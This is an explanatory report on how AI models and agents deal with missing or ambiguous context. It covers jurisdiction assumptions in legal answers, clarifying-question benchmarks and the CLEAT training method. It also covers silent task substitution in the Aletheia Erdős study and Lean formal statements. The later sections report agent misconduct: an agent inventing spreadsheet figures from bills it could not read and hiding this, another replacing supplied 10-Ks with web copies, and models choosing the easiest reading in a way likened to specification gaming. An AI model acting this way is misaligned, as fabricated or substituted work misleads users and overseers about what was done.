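The right answer to a legal question depends on which law applies. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, studied which country's rules models use when a prompt doesn't specify one. They wrote 60 short prompts about matters such as taxes, employment and official complaints, with no clue to the country. One was "Legal protections against discrimination". They gave English and Chinese versions to seven models, four developed in the United States and three in China. For each of the 2,520 answers, an annotator who did not know which model had written it recorded which country's rules it used.

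The table gives the results for the four American models, which were GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B.

| Language of the prompt | Added instruction | US rules | Chinese rules | Another single jurisdiction | Several countries, or general principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | None | 29.2% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 69.6% |
| Chinese | None | 0.8% | 42.9% | 0.0% | 56.3% |
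| English | Give only one answer | 69.6% | 0.8% | 21.2% | 8.3% |
| Chinese | Give only one answer | 0.0% | 58.8% | 0.8% | 40.4% |

Without added instructions, the models usually avoided committing to one country, which is sensible when they don't know where the user lives. Telling them to be direct and concise made little difference. When they were told to give only one answer, they did commit, and the language of the prompt mostly determined the country. The Chinese models followed the same pattern, using US rules for 81.1% of English prompts when told to give one answer. Language is a poor guide to the relevant country when an immigrant asks about German unemployment insurance in English, or a Chinese student asks about a lease in London.

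Wang and Suresh did not measure whether anyone relied on the wrong rules, and their prompts are shorter than most real questions. Their labels have no separate category for answers that ask which country the user means. They cite two signs of real consequences. One is a press report about Canadian accountants who had to correct AI-generated advice that applied US tax rules to their clients. The other is a guide to British employment disputes, which warns that chatbots use foreign law and miss tribunal deadlines. Both are anecdotal, but missing a deadline can end a claim whatever its merits.

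Checking that the cited statutes exist will not catch this error, because the statutes can be real but belong to another country.

### A furniture sale and the Amsterdam courts

*Metamodel-Guided Model Generation with Layered Constraints* (2025) describes a case in which a model settled a legal question too early. A French consumer buys furniture online from a Dutch trader and separately confirms a clause selecting the Amsterdam courts. The model inferred that the Amsterdam courts had jurisdiction because the trader was domiciled in the Netherlands.

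Under EU rules, a defendant's domicile generally determines which country's courts can hear a case, not which city's. Consumers can often sue at home if the trader directed its business to their country, and the rules restrict clauses that choose a court before a dispute has arisen. Legal experts who reviewed the answer judged it unacceptable and pointed out that confirming the clause separately does not automatically make it valid. A consumer who relied on the answer might sue in Amsterdam when she could have sued in France.

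Another answer to the same case made its conclusion depend on the consumer rules and the requirements for a valid clause, and the experts judged it conditionally acceptable. Lawyers often write this way, and a conditional answer helps a client by identifying the facts she needs to check.

The automatic scoring had passed the answer that the experts rejected. In a case about a defendant based in China, the facts did not establish whether German law gave the German courts jurisdiction. The scoring rejected the model's answer because its value for one field differed from the prescribed one, but the experts found its explanation acceptable. Automatic scoring can miss whether an answer claims more than the facts allow.

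### Date, client position and house style

Other unstated facts can change the right legal answer. The property lawyer's client may be able to use a break right if the notice deadline is next month, but not if it passed last week. A cap on liability that protects a supplier may be bad for its customer, so whether the clause is acceptable depends on which of them is the client. If one of the forty shops is in Glasgow, Scots law will probably govern its lease. One firm may want every doubtful clause flagged, while another wants a one-page memo listing only the serious ones.

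Recent legal benchmarks partly mark how models handle missing context. For *LexRubric* (2026), legal experts wrote 12,337 marking criteria, guided by standards that cover seeking information, adapting to another jurisdiction, tailoring communication and answering under uncertainty. *PLawBench* (2026) marks models on identifying the material facts and following procedure. These schemes reward a model for pointing out missing information if the experts who wrote them anticipated the gap. They do not measure how much worse an answer gets when a fact is missing.

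*SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, found that the leading benchmarks now have a language model apply criteria written by experts for each task. Some benchmarks do little to check these automatic judges. One reports that its judges agree with one another but not whether they agree with humans. Another validated its judge on only three exam scripts, all of which had passed, and others publish no agreement figures at all. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), experts assessed the same legal work both against a marking scheme and by choosing which of two versions they preferred, so the two methods can be compared.

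Neither method removes the need for context. An expert can't reliably grade a contract review without knowing which side the client is on, and an expert from another firm may mark down a memo that follows its own firm's house style.

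## Do models notice the gap and ask about it?

When a request leaves something open, a model can ask a clarifying question, state an assumption and proceed, or miss the gap and carry on. If the property lawyer doesn't specify whose break rights matter, a model that misses the gap might summarise only the tenants' rights without saying so. If she needed the landlords' rights too, the model has silently substituted a narrower task.

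### How often research agents ask

Wen and colleagues counted these three responses in their study of deep research agents. To learn what people leave out, they first collected two weeks of questions from three junior researchers, who reworded a question whenever the report did not answer it. In 176 cases, the final version included information missing from the first. The junior researchers had left out the scope, such as a period or place, in 45% of these cases, a precise technical term in 37%, and their preferences about the answer in 33%.

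Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of information from questions in three existing benchmarks. They tested DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch, two fairly small open models trained for this work, and GPT-5.4 with search tools. The agents' standing instructions included no warning that a question might be incomplete. The table shows what the agents did when all three kinds of information were missing.

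| Agent | Question set | Asked | Stated an assumption | Missed the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | ResearchQA | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| DR Tulu | ScholarQA-Bench | 1.0% | 12.9% | 86.1% |
| DR Tulu | DeepResearch Bench | 1.0% | 51.0% | 48.0% |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | ResearchQA | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | ScholarQA-Bench | 12.9% | 13.9% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | DeepResearch Bench | 12.6% | 32.6% | 54.7% |
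| Tongyi DeepResearch | ResearchQA | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | ScholarQA-Bench | 0.5% | 15.5% | 84.0% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | DeepResearch Bench | 2.0% | 18.0% | 80.0% |

A language model assigned these labels, and it agreed closely with the researchers on a sample of 192 responses.

The quality of the reports fell as the questions became vaguer. These are the average scores on ResearchQA, out of 100, for how well each report met the needs behind the original question:

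| Agent | Complete question | Preferences removed | Scope removed | Technical terms made vague | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 79.1 | 69.4 | 61.5 | 56.5 | 29.4 |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | 61.0 | 49.6 | 46.6 | 44.9 | 21.5 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 84.0 | 76.3 | 68.1 | 62.4 | 33.4 |

Only 27 of the ResearchQA questions stated any preferences, so the preferences column is less reliable than the others. Scores fell less on ScholarQA-Bench, where GPT-5.4 dropped from 52.4 to 37.7 when all three kinds of information were missing.

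GPT-5.4 asked much less often when the question still looked complete. With only the scope removed, it asked in 1.7% of ResearchQA runs and never on the other two sets, although its ResearchQA score fell by 14 points. A question without its scope often reads as a sensible, broader question. One question was about inhaling tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, to treat bleeding after a tonsil operation. Without the mention of tonsils, DR Tulu wrote mainly about bleeding from the lungs, and its score fell from 83 to 42. But when Wen and colleagues removed "moderate-to-severe" from a question about eczema treatment, the agent covered severe cases anyway and kept its full score.

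In three of the four conditions, reports that stated an assumption lost more quality than reports that missed the gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may notice only the harder gaps, where any guess is likely to be wrong, so the result does not show that stating an assumption makes a report worse. The scoring also measures how well a report meets the original need, and probably gives no credit for admitting a guess. The admission can still be useful, because a doctor who reads "I have assumed you mean bleeding from the lungs" can stop there if she meant something else.

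### Recognising a gap without mentioning it

A model that misses a gap may still be able to recognise it. In *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), Su and Cardie found that models could often identify an ambiguous question when asked to judge whether it was ambiguous, but seldom revealed any doubt when told to answer it. Models given retrieved documents were less likely to ask or to indicate that they needed more information, whether or not the question was ambiguous. This may be a particular problem at work, where requests usually come with documents. For example, a one-line request could look complete when it comes with a folder of forty leases.

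Some questions do not help the user supply what is missing. *ClarEval* (2026), by Li, Wu and Chang, tests coding agents on ambiguous instructions. When the agents had only one turn, they most often failed by choosing a likely meaning without comment, such as taking "clean up" the data to mean deleting incomplete rows. Some noticed a problem but asked only "Can you provide more details?", which leaves the user to work out which details are needed. Others invented a constraint, such as assuming that the data was already sorted. The benchmark counts this as a failure, although an agent that tells the user about such an assumption gives them a chance to object.

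### Requests that cannot be carried out

Sometimes no reasonable guess can fill the gap in a request, because what the user asked for does not exist. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a GPT-4o agent that had to sort a list of incidents by two columns, "Company eye" and "Incident state". The task's designers had made up the first name from random words. The agent opened the column settings, where it could see every available column. It could have messaged the user or reported that the task was impossible, but it selected "Company" and continued.

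A person might also guess that "Company eye" was a slip for "Company", but would probably state that assumption. Other agents in the benchmark clicked on an unrelated button as if it were the missing field, or skipped the impossible part and submitted the rest. One was about to order six laptops without a configuration that the user had specified but the order form did not offer.

To compare models fairly, Zhang and colleagues gave each one the same complete record of a task up to the point where the problem had become visible, then looked only at its next action. They tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 Flash, and open models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. Among the models with complete results, Gemini 2.5 Flash carried on as if the goal were achievable least often, in 41.2% of cases, and Llama 3.3 70B did so most often, in 65.0%. The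 rate for GPT-4o was 59.3%. These rates are approximate, because the scoring model's results matched human labels in only 75.6% of a sample.

All of those models are now old. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 263 pairs of tasks. One task in each pair is straightforward, and the other differs in a single respect that should make the agent stop or ask, such as a missing detail, an ambiguous action or conflicting evidence. An agent gets credit only if it handles both correctly, so one that always acts and one that always refuses both score zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best with 59.5%, and 13 of the 17 models scored below 50%. Models that were better at completing tasks were not consistently better at stopping when they should.

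This test is different from MIRAGE-Bench and broader, so comparing their scores does not show how much models improved in between. Each model attempted each task only once, and language models wrote the tasks, though human annotators judged at least 94% of a sample to be well designed. The problem seems to persist in newer models. In AM-Bench, which included GPT-5.6 Sol, agents rarely asked about missing constraints.

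Liu and colleagues also found agents that objected too late. For example, a user asks an agent to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next departure. The agent cancels the flight before it discovers that no suitable seat exists, so the user has no flight by the time the agent accurately reports the problem.

### When is a question worth asking?

A question costs the user time, so it is worth asking only if it is likely to save more time than it takes. Let *p* be the chance that the model's own reading of the request is wrong, *R* the cost of redoing the work if it is, and *q* the cost of answering the question. If the model proceeds without asking, the expected cost of rework is *p* × *R*. If it asks, and the answer settles the matter, the cost is *q*. It should therefore ask when

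*p* × *R* > *q*

Suppose there is a 30% chance that the model has misunderstood whose break rights the lawyer needs. Fixing the mistake would take her 60 minutes, and answering a question would take her 5. Proceeding without asking would lead to an average of 0.3 × 60 = 18 minutes of rework, so the model should ask. With these times, asking saves her time on average whenever the chance of a mistake is above 5/60, or about 8%.

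An answer does not always remove the risk of a mistake. If it reduces the chance from 30% to 10%, the question saves 0.2 × 60 = 12 minutes of expected rework, which is still more than the 5 minutes the lawyer spends answering. A general question such as "Can you provide more details?" may leave the chance at 30%, so the lawyer spends 5 minutes answering and still faces 18 minutes of expected rework.

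A stated assumption changes the calculation because she can spot a mistake sooner. Suppose that 40 of the 60 minutes she loses to a wrong guess come from discovering it late, after she has copied the table into a letter to her client. Suppose also that a note at the top of the summary takes a minute to read and lets her catch the mistake at once. A wrong guess then loses her 20 minutes instead of 60. If the guess is wrong with probability *p*, she loses 1 + 20*p* minutes on average, including the minute spent reading the note.

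| Chance that the guess is wrong | Proceed without comment | State the assumption | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.2 minutes | 1.4 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 10% | 6 minutes | 3 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 30% | 18 minutes | 7 minutes | 5 minutes |

On these figures, the model should ask when the chance of a mistake is above 20%, and state its assumption in a note when the chance is between 2.5% and 20%. Below 2.5%, the note takes more time than it saves. The benefit depends on her reading the note. If she overlooks it half the time, perhaps because it is on the last page, the expected time lost at a 30% chance of a mistake rises from 7 minutes to 12.5.

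The calculation also assumes that she eventually notices the mistake. If she doesn't, and the client buys the shops relying on the wrong summary, the loss could be far greater than an hour's work. This is another reason to ask, and to state any assumption that she could not easily detect from the work.

### Asking before the user leaves

An agent that will work unattended should ask its questions early, while someone is there to answer them. Suppose the lawyer starts an agent at six in the evening and goes home half an hour later. She can answer its question in 5 minutes at six, but if it asks at ten, it will have to wait until morning for a reply. If it guesses instead, she may have to redo every later step that depends on the guess.

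Before asking a question, the agent should check whether the files answer it, since listing a folder takes none of the lawyer's time. If they don't, it should ask before taking any action that is hard to reverse. In the flight example, it could have looked for a window seat before cancelling anything. In 166 of the 263 pairs in AgentAbstain, the agent could detect the problem from the request or the list of tools alone. In the other 97 it had to use its tools first, so even a careful agent will find some gaps after the user has left. It can then postpone the part that depends on the answer, finish the rest and leave the question for the user. If it can't separate the two, it can choose the interpretation whose results are easiest to undo and state that assumption at the top of its report.

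### Training a model to ask

To use this rule, a model must roughly estimate how likely its guess is to be wrong and how much an answer would help. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) points out that developers train models mainly to answer questions, not to decide when a request needs clarifying. One remedy is to reward models for asking questions whose answers clarify what the user wants.

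However, information about the user is not always useful for the task. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the user prefers reveals something about them but cannot help with the choice, whereas asking when they need to arrive can settle it.

CLEAT therefore trains a model on how much each question improves the result. The training works as follows:

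1. The system takes an unfinished conversation with a simulated user whose real goal is known to the system but not to the model. It draws up a list of up to six things the model could ask about.
2. It copies the conversation and finishes it several times. In two copies, the model proceeds as it normally would, which may include asking a question of its own. In three others, the system first puts a question from the list to the user and adds the reply.
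3. It scores each finished task and subtracts the average score for proceeding from the average score after a particular question. If proceeding scores 0.5 on average and asking about the arrival time first scores 0.8, that question is worth 0.3.
4. It uses the results to train two things. A small program called a controller learns to predict the value of a question from the conversation so far, and the model itself learns to choose useful questions and act on the answers.
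5. It repeats the process with the updated model, because a question can become more or less valuable as the model improves.

After training, the controller asks the user the question with the highest predicted value, if that value is above zero. This is close to the rule *p* × *R* > *q*, with the benefit and burden of a question combined in the task score. But if a benchmark's score doesn't count the user's time, CLEAT applies no penalty for asking, apart from any limit on the length of the conversation. A question that slightly improves the expected result would then seem worth asking even if it took the lawyer five minutes to answer.

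Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and tested it on IN3, a benchmark of vague and clear instructions. The trained model asked before answering on 85.6% of the vague instructions. Its judgement accuracy, the share of all instructions on which it correctly asked or proceeded, was 83.95%.

Either figure alone could be misleading. A model that asked about everything would score 100% on the first without distinguishing vague instructions from clear ones. Its judgement accuracy, the second figure, would equal the share of instructions that were vague, so it would be 50% if half of them were vague and 80% if 80% were.

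Overall accuracy is lower than accuracy on vague instructions, so accuracy on clear ones must be lower than the overall figure. The system must therefore have asked a needless question on more than 16% of the clear instructions. The rate would be about 18% if half the benchmark's instructions were vague, and about 23% if four fifths were.

This is still a large improvement, since the model's judgement accuracy was 65.74% before training. Training the model to imitate example conversations raised its accuracy to 77.47%, but ordinary training on task outcomes, without the paired comparisons, left it almost unchanged at 66.05%. A version of the method that rewards information about the user's goal reached 66.67%. The CLEAT team ran these competing methods itself, so the methods' own developers might have got better results.

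A model that asks at the right time may still not get all the details it needs. On vague instructions, the CLEAT model recovered 67.58% of the missing details, weighted by importance, compared with 54.26% before training. In AskMind, a test of problems with information removed, it obtained everything it needed in only 34.87% of tasks. In one of these, a modular arithmetic problem with the modulus deleted, it asked for the modulus and solved the problem, while two models trained by other methods assumed a value and answered incorrectly.

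Huang and colleagues trained no model larger than Qwen3-8B and used only simulated users. Their training also replayed the same conversation with the same user several times, which is hard to do with a real person. The results show that practice can teach a small model to ask better questions, but not how much the same training would help a frontier model.

### The cost of needless questions

A model that asks too many questions wastes time and can also do worse work. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) compares several strategies on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, with a simulated user. A strategy of asking for clarification reduced incorrect assumptions from an average of 0.81 to 0.28. But average conversation length rose from 1.90 to 4.20, repeated questions from 0.12 to 1.83, and irrelevant questions from 0.02 to 0.91, while accuracy fell from 63.47% to 59.80%. DisPO, a strategy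 that mixed questions with assumptions, reduced incorrect assumptions only to 0.68, but kept conversations short and accuracy slightly above the baseline.

A similar problem occurs in medicine, where one of the models that Yang and Wu tested requested more evidence in half of the cases where it already had all of it. A simulated patient or user will keep answering unnecessary questions, but a busy lawyer may ignore them or stop using the model.

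Grouping questions saves the user time. Suppose the lawyer's request has five gaps, each with a 5% chance of a wrong guess that would take an hour to fix. The expected rework is 5 × 0.05 × 60 = 15 minutes. Five separate interruptions of 5 minutes each would take 25 minutes, so the model should not ask one question at a time. A single message with all five questions, each with a suggested answer, might take her 8 minutes. Listing the five assumptions at the top of the summary would take even less time, as long as she can correct a wrong one quickly.

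## How does a hard request become an easier one?

A model that neither asks a question nor states an assumption still has to interpret the request. In most professional work, people can disagree about whether its interpretation was fair. Experts can judge this more firmly in research mathematics, because a proof establishes one exact statement that they can compare with the question.

The fullest evidence concerns the problems left by the prolific twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, has collected them on a website since 2023, and it held 1,179 problems in early 2026. Erdős sometimes worded his problems ambiguously, according to Quanta Magazine, and the website gives the definitions readers should assume. Its label "open" means roughly that at least one professional mathematician searched online for a published solution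 and found none.

### From 700 problems to 13 answers

In December 2025, Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave the 700 problems then marked open to Aletheia, a mathematics agent that runs on the company's Gemini Deep Think model. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, explains how the agent works. A generator writes a solution in ordinary mathematical prose, a verifier checks it, and a reviser tries to repair any faults. The cycle continues until the verifier approves a solution or the agent reaches a limit on attempts. The team made checking a separate step because the model could then recognise flaws it had missed while writing.

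Aletheia can also report that it has no solution. On an internal set of PhD-level exercises, it answered fewer than 60%, and more than 82% of those answers were right. Its Erdős answers had therefore passed a check that often leads it to give up. The table shows how the mathematicians graded them.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers that Aletheia's verifier passed | 212 |
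| Answers that people could mark as right or wrong | 200 |
| Fundamentally flawed answers | 137 |
| Technically correct answers | 63 |
| Correct answers to the intended problem | 13 |

Of the 63 correct answers, 50 (79%) solved a problem that Erdős did not mean to pose. Of the other 13, the companion paper counts four as new solutions, none substantial enough for a research paper of its own. The remaining nine were already in the literature.

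People found the misreadings hard to spot. Most of the mathematicians who did the initial grading were not experts in the relevant areas. The last part of the project was the slowest. Experts checked whether the correct answers were already published and whether they addressed the intended problem, which reduced the count substantially, to 13.

### The other 50

In most of the 50 cases, Aletheia lacked the website's definitions and interpreted a technical term in another valid sense, which often made the problem trivial. One such term was "convolution", an operation that combines two sequences of numbers into a third.

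Mathematicians use "convolution" for at least two different operations. To find the *n*th term of an additive convolution, you take every pair of positive whole numbers that add up to *n*, multiply the matching terms of the two sequences, and total the results. For a Dirichlet convolution, you do the same for every pair whose product is *n*. If every term of both sequences is 1, the result is the number of pairs. For *n* = 6, the additive version gives 5 (1+5, 2+4, 3+3, 4+2 and 5+1) and the Dirichlet version gives 4 (1×6, 2×3, 3×2 and 6×1).

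One invented question about this convolution is whether the *n*th and (*n*+2)th terms both equal 2 for infinitely many *n*.

- On the Dirichlet reading, a term equals 2 exactly when *n* is prime, because a prime has only the pairs 1×*n* and *n*×1. The question then asks whether infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. This is the twin prime conjecture, which mathematicians have tried to prove for well over a century.
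- On the additive reading, the two terms are *n* − 1 and *n* + 1. They can never both equal 2, so the answer is no.

An agent that takes the additive reading can give a correct one-line proof. A number theorist would suspect a misunderstanding as soon as the question turned out to be so easy.

In this case, the missing context led directly to the task substitution. The prompt left out a definition, and Aletheia used a different one, which changed the problem. This meets the three conditions for silent substitution if the answer does not warn the reader that the term has another meaning. Even a proof that defines its terms may not help, because a reader who does not know the website's convention has no reason to object.

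In other cases the problem statement was faulty because of a misprint or omission on the website or in Erdős's own papers. Erdős 75 concerns graphs, which are sets of points with lines between some of them. The points are coloured so that no line joins two points of the same colour. The problem asks whether a graph can need an uncountable infinity of colours even though every large finite part of it contains a big group of points with no lines between them. Aletheia found a correct answer by applying a theorem published in 2020. The team learned that the website's version was not the intended one only when outside experts looked at the answer.

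The website had accurately copied the problem from a 1995 paper in which Erdős misstated it, although he stated it correctly in two other papers. Feng and colleagues show that a stronger version of the question lacked a limit on the number of points in the graph. Another of their models had proved that version using a graph with more points than the missing limit would allow.

Aletheia solved the problem it received in Erdős 75, so it did not substitute anything. The request itself was wrong, though an expert might have noticed the discrepancy between the papers and asked about it. Feng and colleagues do not say how many of the 50 had this cause, only that confusion over definitions was the usual cause.

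### Why the easy reading wins

In the companion paper, Feng and colleagues report that when a question is ambiguous, the model tends to take the reading that is easiest to answer, even if a human expert would find it obviously unintended. They compare this to specification gaming, and training may well contribute to it. The finding is a qualitative observation by people who read many of the outputs, not a measured rate.

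Repeated attempts could produce some of the same pattern even if an agent doesn't prefer easy readings, because it will solve easier problems more often. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 attempts at ambiguous problems and takes the intended reading nine times out of ten. The success rates in this table are invented.

| Reading | Attempts | Attempts that produce an accepted proof | Accepted proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
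| Intended | 900 | 1% | 9 |
| Easier | 100 | 80% | 80 |

Of the 89 accepted proofs, 80 answer the wrong problem, although the agent usually read the question correctly. The Erdős figures cover only answers that passed the verifier, so they cannot show how much of the pattern comes from the interpretations Aletheia chose and how much comes from this filtering.

Extra attempts can make the problem worse. In the example, each attempt has an 8% chance of producing an accepted proof of the easier problem (10% × 80%). If the agent cannot solve the intended problem and its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one such proof in 30 attempts is 1 − 0.92³⁰, or about 92%. Aletheia's attempts are not independent, since it revises earlier drafts, but the same risk applies to any system that keeps trying until a checker accepts something.

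### Why a checker does not notice

Aletheia's verifier had no more access to the website's definitions than its generator did. If it checked the one-line answer to the convolution question using the additive definition, it would find every step correct. The 137 flawed answers show that it also misses ordinary mistakes, but a verifier that caught every such mistake would still have passed the other 50.

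Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Its proof checker, a small program called the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. Somebody must first translate the problem into Lean. The kernel checks the proof against that translation and has no access to what the original author meant.

*Formal Conjectures* (2026), a paper on an open collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, shows how translating a problem into Lean can change its answer. If the numbers in 1 ÷ 2 × 2 are fractions, the answer is 1. If they are Lean's whole numbers, division rounds down, so 1 ÷ 2 is 0 and the answer is 0. When the statement doesn't specify the kind of number, a solver can give either answer with a valid proof. The collection therefore requires problem writers to specify the kind of number in advance.

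Other tools guard against a system that tampers with the Lean environment so that the kernel accepts a proof of something else. They compare the proof with the formal statement, so they cannot detect a formal statement that was wrong from the start. A mathematician still has to read the statement and decide whether it matches the intended problem.

### What happened when people fixed the question

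A system solved the intended version of Erdős 728 once people had agreed what that was. The problem involves factorials, such as 5! = 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. It asks for whole numbers *a*, *b* and *n*, with *a* and *b* both larger than some fixed fraction of *n*, such that *a*! × *b*! divides *n*! × (*a* + *b* − *n*)! exactly. The main question is how large the gap *a* + *b* − *n* can be.

The website's version required the gap, *a* + *b* − *n*, to be larger than a multiple of the natural logarithm of *n*, but set no upper limit. That makes the problem trivial. If *a* = *n*, the gap equals *b*, so *a*! × *b*! and *n*! × (*a* + *b* − *n*)! are the same number, and one divides the other.

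The corrected version requires a gap between two chosen multiples of log *n*. When *n* is a million, log *n* is about 13.8, so a gap between one and two times log *n* must be from 14 to 27. If *b* must also be more than 1% of *n*, the trick of setting *a* = *n* gives a gap of more than 10,000, which is far too large.

*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) describes how people settled the question. On 4 January 2026, Kevin Barreto announced a Lean proof that Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, had produced from an informal argument by GPT-5.2 Pro. The website's wording of the problem was vague at the time, and it was unclear whether Barreto's version was the one Erdős intended. Participants in the website's forum treated the proof as a partial result and identified the version they thought Erdős meant. On 5 January, Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument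 could handle that version. It produced an extended argument, and by the next day Aristotle had a formal proof.

According to Sothanaphan, Barreto supplied no mathematical idea between the two proofs. The statement of the problem changed, which suggests that the system had stopped at an easier version because it lacked context, not because the intended one was too hard. The mathematician Terence Tao judged that the AI had solved the problem "more or less autonomously" after some initial feedback, according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem*. A forum participant who had often found earlier solutions to problems credited to AI found none this time.

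This is a single, well-publicised success, and the problem was not especially hard by research standards. Carl Pomerance soon reached much the same result by extending his own earlier method, which uses similar ideas. The case does not show that Aletheia could have solved the intended versions of its 50 problems. The study includes no run with the definitions supplied, so it is unknown how many Aletheia would have solved and how many it would have given up on.

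The Lean version of Erdős 728 also lacked the upper limit until its maintainers corrected it. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 728*, the page for the corrected statement, notes that the website was showing a trivial version and says the Barreto proof "appears to answer the question in the spirit it was intended".

### Where formal statements go wrong

The maintainers of the Lean collection have fixed 291 statements that did not match the intended mathematics. *Formal Conjectures* classifies the errors by their source.

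| Where the error entered | Type | Example | Number fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into Lean | Syntactic | A misplaced bracket changes a formula | 9 |
| Translation into Lean | Semantic | Lean's natural numbers include 0, which the author overlooked | 103 |
| Translation into Lean | Misrepresentation | The translation omits a condition that is in the text | 140 |
| Unstated detail in an accurate text | Implicit convention | The text means "for all large enough numbers" but does not say so | 23 |
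| Faulty source | Reporting | "At most" in one paper is missing from a later one | 15 |
| Faulty source | Mathematical | Erdős 728 has no upper limit on the gap | 1 |

Translation accounts for 252 of the 291 errors, or 87%. A formal proof removes doubt about the steps, but the problem can change when it is translated into formal language. Aletheia avoided this risk by working in ordinary prose. Implicit conventions most resemble the missing definitions that misled Aletheia. They make up only 8% of the total, but the table counts errors that somebody noticed and fixed, so their true share may be higher. A Lean expert who does not know the mathematical field will find a missing convention harder to repair than a misplaced bracket.

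An unfaithful statement can be as hard as the intended one, or harder. The maintainers audited 100 statements from the collection, excluding open problems, and found that at least 14 did not match their sources. Of those 14, seven were still valid problems of equal or greater difficulty, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended.

Automated provers regularly attempt the collection's statements, and when people inspect the resulting proofs, they mainly find mistakes that made the statements easier to prove, as expected from the filtering example. The maintainers therefore treat a proof of an open conjecture as a reason to check the conjecture's wording, and a person examines every such proof. Writing a problem in Lean can also improve the original question. Several attempts to do this for Erdős 978 showed that it needed extra conditions, and the website's version now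 includes them.

### What newer systems do with an ambiguous statement

The Erdős study used a Gemini model from November 2025, which Feng and colleagues describe as substantially weaker than its January successor. In February 2026 they ran Aletheia with two newer models on FirstProof, a set of ten problems that mathematicians had solved in their own research but not yet published. They copied in the problem statements unchanged. Both runs answered the same six problems and returned nothing for the other four.

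The agent solved Problem 5 correctly in one run and misinterpreted the question in the other. The headline results take the better run for each problem, so they show Problem 5 as solved. A user who had run the agent only once might have received the answer based on the misinterpretation.

One misreading in 12 answers is a much lower rate than in the Erdős study. But the mathematicians who set these problems had recently worked on them and were writing for a test, so their statements were probably clearer than decades-old notes. The sample is also too small to give a reliable rate. The misreading does show that stronger models can still answer the wrong question, and that comparing two runs can reveal the error.

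Some recent evaluations avoid the issue by fixing the statement in advance. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses 68 of the 652 problems still open in August 2026 and requires systems to prove or disprove each one in Lean, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%). By 29 October, Epoch AI (2026) counted 17 of the 68 as solved, with or without AI. GPT-6 Astra's score is not comparable with Aletheia's because Bloom picked the problems for their interest and difficulty. It measures whether a system can solve a precise problem, not what it would do with a vague one.

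Mathematicians have also used statements fixed in advance to check major claims. After a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, was informally announced in 2026, a formal proof confirmed it against a statement already in the Lean collection. OpenAI used the collection's statement for its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. According to *Formal Conjectures*, OpenAI changed only technical details such as imports and notation. Because others had written the statement before anyone had a proof, OpenAI could not have chosen an easier reading to suit its result.

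## Where else do models swap the task?

Outside mathematics, a request is rarely exact enough to compare with the finished work, so researchers looking for silent substitution in office work, accounting, research and programming need other evidence. They record everything an agent does, break its tools on purpose, plant contradictions in its files, or set a task that nobody can complete honestly. Some studies measure how often agents substitute something easier, and others describe a few striking cases.

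### The bills an agent could not read

Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, compared people with agents on 16 tasks covering data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. They hired three freelancers with relevant experience for each task. They gave the same work to ChatGPT Agent, Manus and two versions of the open-source agent OpenHands, one running on GPT-4o and the other on Claude Sonnet 4. A program checked the results at several points in each task. The agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than the people's.

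In one task, the agent had to copy data from pictures of bills into a spreadsheet, which is trivial for a person. The agent struggled to extract the figures, so it made up plausible ones instead and delivered a finished Excel file. It did not mention that it had made them up, even in its own working notes.

Wang and colleagues found this because they had recorded every action and the state of the screen. They also used a language model to divide each recording into steps and label them, but the labels for steps like this one often just repeated the user's instruction. The label here described a script for extracting data from five receipts, when the script contained five invented entries, so a supervisor who read only the labels would have seen nothing wrong.

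When the researchers showed the agent how people had approached the job, it looked at the bills one at a time, collected the figures and produced a correct spreadsheet. This was one trial on one task, but it suggests that the agent had not reached the limit of its abilities when it started inventing numbers.

A user gave another agent some 10-Ks, the annual reports that American listed companies file with their regulator, and asked it to write a report from them. The agent had trouble extracting numbers from the PDFs, so it searched the web for 10-Ks and used the files it found instead. This probably did little harm, because the reports are public and the web copies may have been identical. If the documents had been private, like the lawyer's leases, the search could only have found different ones.

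Wang and colleagues describe fabrication as common, but the gap in success rates does not measure how common it is, because the gap also includes arithmetic mistakes, misread instructions and trouble with file formats. The bills and the 10-Ks are therefore best treated as well-documented anecdotes.

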